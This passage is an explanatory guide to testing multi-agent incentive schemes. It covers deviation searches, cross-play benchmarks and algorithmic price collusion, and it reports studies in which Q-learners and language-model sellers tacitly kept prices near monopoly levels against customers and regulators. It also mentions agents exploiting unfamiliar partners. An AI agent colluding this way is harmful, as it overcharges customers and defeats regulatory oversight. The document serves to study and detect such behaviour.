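### Search for profitable deviations

The principal next checks whether any agent could gain by behaving differently. It freezes every agent but one and trains a replacement for the remaining agent to maximize its own reward. As with exploitability, the measured gain is only a lower bound on the largest possible gain, so the search should last at least as long as the original training. If the gain is large, a learning agent will probably find a way to get it too.

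Scripted deviations are quicker to test but easier to get wrong. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) tests them in 20 games that mix cooperation with competition. In 504 tests, a player that suddenly stopped cooperating never gained at its partners' expense. A player that gradually cooperated less over the last fifth of the episode gained in six of the games, by at most 0.41%. All the players followed scripts, so these results describe the rules of the games and not how trained agents would behave.

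The principal then keeps the agents' policies fixed and looks for a change to its rule that would raise its payoff, such as withholding a bonus once the work is done. If it finds one, the scheme works only when the principal can commit to the original rule.

Several agents may also gain by deviating together when none would gain alone. The principal tests for this by training them on the sum of their earnings, including the payments it makes to them.

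### Replace the co-players

Agents that trained together may rely on habits that only they share. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a standard test for this with about 85 scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* has more than 250. Researchers can train their agents in each environment for as long as they like, but the test includes agents they didn't train with. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority, which shows whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents join. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to the other agents' conventions without further training.

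The main score is the average return of the tested agents, so agents that exploit strangers can score well. *Melting Pot 2.0* therefore suggests also measuring the strangers' average return and how equally they share it. A principal whose agents will deal with the public needs those figures too.

Designers can also tailor agents to the test. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Melting Pot contest in which 23 teams faced 51 scenarios they had not seen. The winner used hand-written rules for particular environments, and the top entries did especially well in scenarios that didn't require cooperation. A principal should therefore examine scores from the scenarios where cooperation matters, separately from the overall average.

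The Concordia contest applied the same design to language models. It had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). Every agent used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote the code around it, such as the agent's memory. The agents had to haggle over fruit, agree on a pub, organise a strike, negotiate an alliance between villages, and play social dilemmas on a reality show.

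The agents averaged 0.426 in the final scenarios, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible score) to 1 (the best). Only five did significantly better than the baseline, a simple "rational" agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or following conventions. Several participants had scored much higher on the practice scenarios and may have overfitted to them. Gemma 2 is now an old and small model, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

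Scores can also hide how agents reached a result. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of 24 mixed-motive games, compares language models' actions with their reasoning and messages. The best models got better results than people, but people were more consistent across actions, reasoning and messages.

### Vary the incentive

If a scheme works for the reason its designer gives, behaviour should change when the incentive crosses the calculated threshold. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the fine for defecting must exceed 2, so the principal should train agents with fines above and below 2, much as Malenfant varied rewards for language models. If the agents cooperate even without a fine, the fine isn't causing the cooperation. If they switch at a different value, the principal has probably misjudged their payoffs.

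*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that failed this kind of test. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, threats of punishment can keep prices high only if firms remember past behaviour and care about future profits. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, learning algorithms held back output, which kept prices up, but those with no memory and no concern for the future held back the most. Calvano and colleagues therefore suspect that the algorithms failed to learn the best strategy rather than colluded.

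### Change the training reward

A principal that chose its learning algorithm from a published ranking should check that the ranking holds for its own reward. Pant and Yu kept the rules of their 20 games the same and trained 16 algorithms under three rewards: each agent's own payoff, its own payoff plus a weighted share of its partners' payoffs, and the average payoff of all the agents.

In 11 of the 20 games, changing the reward from the first kind to the second changed whether independent or centrally trained learners did best. In a game based on Apple's App Store, the best independent learner was 8.1% ahead of the centrally trained ones when agents received their own payoffs. It was 1.7% behind with the weighted reward and 3.5% behind with the average.

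Some of these changes may be noise, because most comparisons used only seven runs. With the weighted reward, independent learners were 2.9% behind on average in the group of games that includes the App Store, but the 95% confidence interval extended from 6.8% behind to 1.5% ahead. A principal choosing between two algorithms this close should run both on its own task.

### When agents cooperate against the principal

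Agents can also learn to cooperate when the principal wants them to compete, as when sellers collude to keep prices high against a regulator's wishes.

Calvano and colleagues had two simulated sellers set prices repeatedly using Q-learning. Each seller could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. The sellers could not communicate and were not programmed to collude. In experiments of 1,000 sessions each, they usually settled on prices well above the competitive price and somewhat below the monopoly price. With three or four sellers, prices were lower but still well above the competitive level.

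High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the sellers may have learned badly. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the old prices. The researchers interpreted this response as a punishment that made undercutting unprofitable.

One objection is that the sellers took too long to learn. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) puts the training at about a million steps, while German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour. At that rate, training would take 114 years. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say that prices start to rise much earlier. Evidence from real markets also suggests a shorter timescale. After both petrol stations in a local German market adopted pricing software, margins rose over a couple of years.

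Another objection is that the high prices are an artefact of the algorithm. *Artificial Collusion* points out that both sellers have to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, even though another pricing rule would earn more. So much coordination suggests an explicit agreement between the firms. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that sellers can also reach high prices without threats, by fitting a mistaken model of demand and choosing the price that looks best under it. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment in which Q-learners reached competitive prices when they could see what every price would have earned, and high prices when they saw only what their own price earned.

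### Is the punishment real?

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and then froze their policies. Average prices were about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A forced price cut produced the same drop and return as before and lost the seller money in 92% of pairs.

Their other tests suggest that this pattern is not a punishment. When they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other usually also responded by cutting its price. In 89% of pairs, play returned to the same pattern from every possible combination of past prices, so those pairs would have recovered from any disturbance. When the sellers faced a scripted rival that kept its price high until it was undercut and then competed permanently, 77% of them undercut it within four rounds.

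The researchers also calculated each seller's best response to the other seller's fixed policy, which is feasible because there are only 225 (15 × 15) combinations of past prices. The best response earned 17.5% more than the learned policy on average, and in all but one pair at least one seller could have gained by switching. In five further pairs with longer, more stable training, the average gain was 10.4%. Prices apparently stayed high because the sellers had stopped experimenting before they found the better policy.

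When sellers from different pairs met, average prices fell to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. In a separate set of runs, giving sellers 200 possible prices instead of 15 lowered this figure from 64% to 23%. These results apply to small Q-learners, but neural networks may learn real threats.

Customers overpay in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Changing which sellers compete with each other breaks up a pricing pattern that only one pair shares. The effect may be temporary, because Calvano and colleagues found that sellers which kept learning partly restored their high profits over tens of thousands of rounds. A regulator that doesn't know the sellers' costs may also miss the problem, because it can mistake high prices for the competitive prices of firms with higher costs.

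### Language-model sellers

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that language models can set prices without long training in each market, so the objection about training time doesn't apply to them. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets of four sellers that used inexpensive models from four companies. The instructions told each seller to maximise its long-run profit and didn't mention coordination, and the sellers couldn't communicate. Lee ran each market 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. In the table, a profit score of 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level.

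| Models in the market | Average profit score | Median profit score | Average price | Runs that settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude only | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 0.87 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 0.13 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | −0.34 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.97 | 2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers' profits were below the competitive level, but only because their prices had drifted so high that customers stopped buying. A regulator that measured only profits would have mistaken this for competition. Mixing different models did not reliably prevent collusion, since Gemini and Claude together came closest to the monopoly profit.

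In mixed markets, Gemini tended to keep prices high but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. The firm that raises prices is therefore not always the one that profits most, which makes it harder to decide whom to fine. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time, so fear of retaliation probably doesn't explain much of the restraint.

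Language-model sellers set higher prices when they value future profit, as theory predicts. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of patient sellers priced 22% above the competitive level with one model and 57% above it with another. With the second model, sellers that cared only about immediate profit priced 29% below the competitive level. Telling patient sellers not to collude also brought their prices to 29% below that level. Regulators can't rely on this instruction, because the firm that writes the prompt also benefits from high prices.

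### Reporting the results

Each training run counts as one observation, however many rounds it contains. In Lee's markets, different 50-round stretches of the same run gave very similar results, so longer runs would have added little. Rare failures take many runs to find. If one run in ten fails, there is a 59% chance that all five runs in a test will succeed. After ten successes in ten runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 successes in a row.

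The principal should report the worst run and the median as well as the average. Four of the 20 Gemini markets got stuck at a price of 3, far above the monopoly price, and pulled the average profit score well below the median. When Pant and Yu added runs in one game, the returns of four algorithms were 59% to 93% lower. The results seemed to fall into a low group and a high group. A statistical test confirmed this split for two of the algorithms but not for a third with similar-looking results, so Pant and Yu claimed it only for the first two.

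Crashed runs should also be reported. In a game with six agents, three algorithms crashed in all 39 runs with the weighted reward but in only 4 of 39 when agents received their own payoffs. Leaving out the crashed runs would have hidden the most important difference between the two rewards.

Evaluations should report welfare separately from payments and inequality, because a bonus can raise the agents' earnings without producing anything, and total welfare can rise while the poorest agent loses. If the arrangement affects outsiders, as prices affect customers, their welfare should also be reported separately.

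A principal that needs a single score can choose one that gives extra weight to bad results. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) disrupt an apple-picking game and score how well four things hold up: each agent's consumption, the remaining apples, equality, and how long agents go without food. They combine the scores with a harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.6.

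### A sample acceptance report

Suppose six factories discharge waste into a lake that supplies a town. Each has a learning agent that decides every week whether to run a filter. Without the filter, a factory earns 20 and discharges 5 units of waste. With it, the factory earns 14 and discharges 1 unit. Each unit does harm worth 3 to the town. A water authority wants to maximise welfare, defined as the factories' earnings minus the harm to the town. Welfare is 120 − 90 = 30 if no factory filters and 84 − 18 = 66 if all of them do.

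The authority compares each factory's discharge with the average of the other five in the previous week. It charges the factory 2 for every unit above that average and pays it 2 for every unit below. Running the filter therefore improves a factory's payment by 8 and reduces its earnings by 6, a net gain of 2. When discharges are steady, the payments add up to zero.

| Test | Requirement | Result | Verdict |
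| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New agents, average of ten runs | Welfare of at least 60 | 61.8 | Pass |
| New agents, worst run | Welfare of at least 50 | 33 | Fail |
| Lowest-earning factory | At least 13.5 a week | 14.0 | Pass |
| One factory retrained against the others | Gain of at most 0.3 a week | At most 0.1 in nine runs, 1.9 in the tenth | Fail |
| Authority changes its own rule | Gain of at most 1 a week | 0 | Pass |
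| Two factories replaced by ones that never filter | The other four filter in 90% of weeks | 94% | Pass |
| Charge per unit varied | Filtering starts at about 1.5 | 8% of weeks at 1.3, 95% at 1.7 | Pass |
| Factories trained on their joint earnings | Welfare of at least 60 | 31 | Fail |

The authority gains nothing by changing its rule because its objective doesn't count payments. But it owes the factories 48 in the first week that all six filter, and an authority short of money might refuse to pay.

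The tenth run explains two of the failures:

| Weekly average | Nine successful runs | Tenth run | No scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factories' earnings | 85 | 117 | 120 |
| Harm to the town | 20 | 84 | 90 |
| Welfare | 65 | 33 | 30 |

In that run, the factories had almost entirely stopped filtering. When they all discharge 5 units, the average is also 5, so nobody pays anything. If only the agents' earnings had been reported, this run would have looked like the best of the ten.

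A single factory in the tenth run could have gained 1.9 a week by filtering, so the others weren't deterring it with threats. The agents had probably stopped exploring too early. More exploration might fix this run, but it would not fix the scheme, because the test with joint earnings shows that the factories gain if they all stop filtering together. They could also keep this up deliberately by threatening to resume filtering permanently if any factory filtered alone. That factory would earn 22 a week for two weeks and 14 a week from then on, instead of a steady 20, so the threat works if the discount factor is at least 0.5 per week.

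The authority should therefore replace the moving average with a fixed standard of 1 unit and rerun all the tests. A factory that stops filtering would then save 6 but pay 8 every week, whatever the others do. If the authority sets the standard slightly too high or too low, some money changes hands unnecessarily, but the incentive to filter stays the same.
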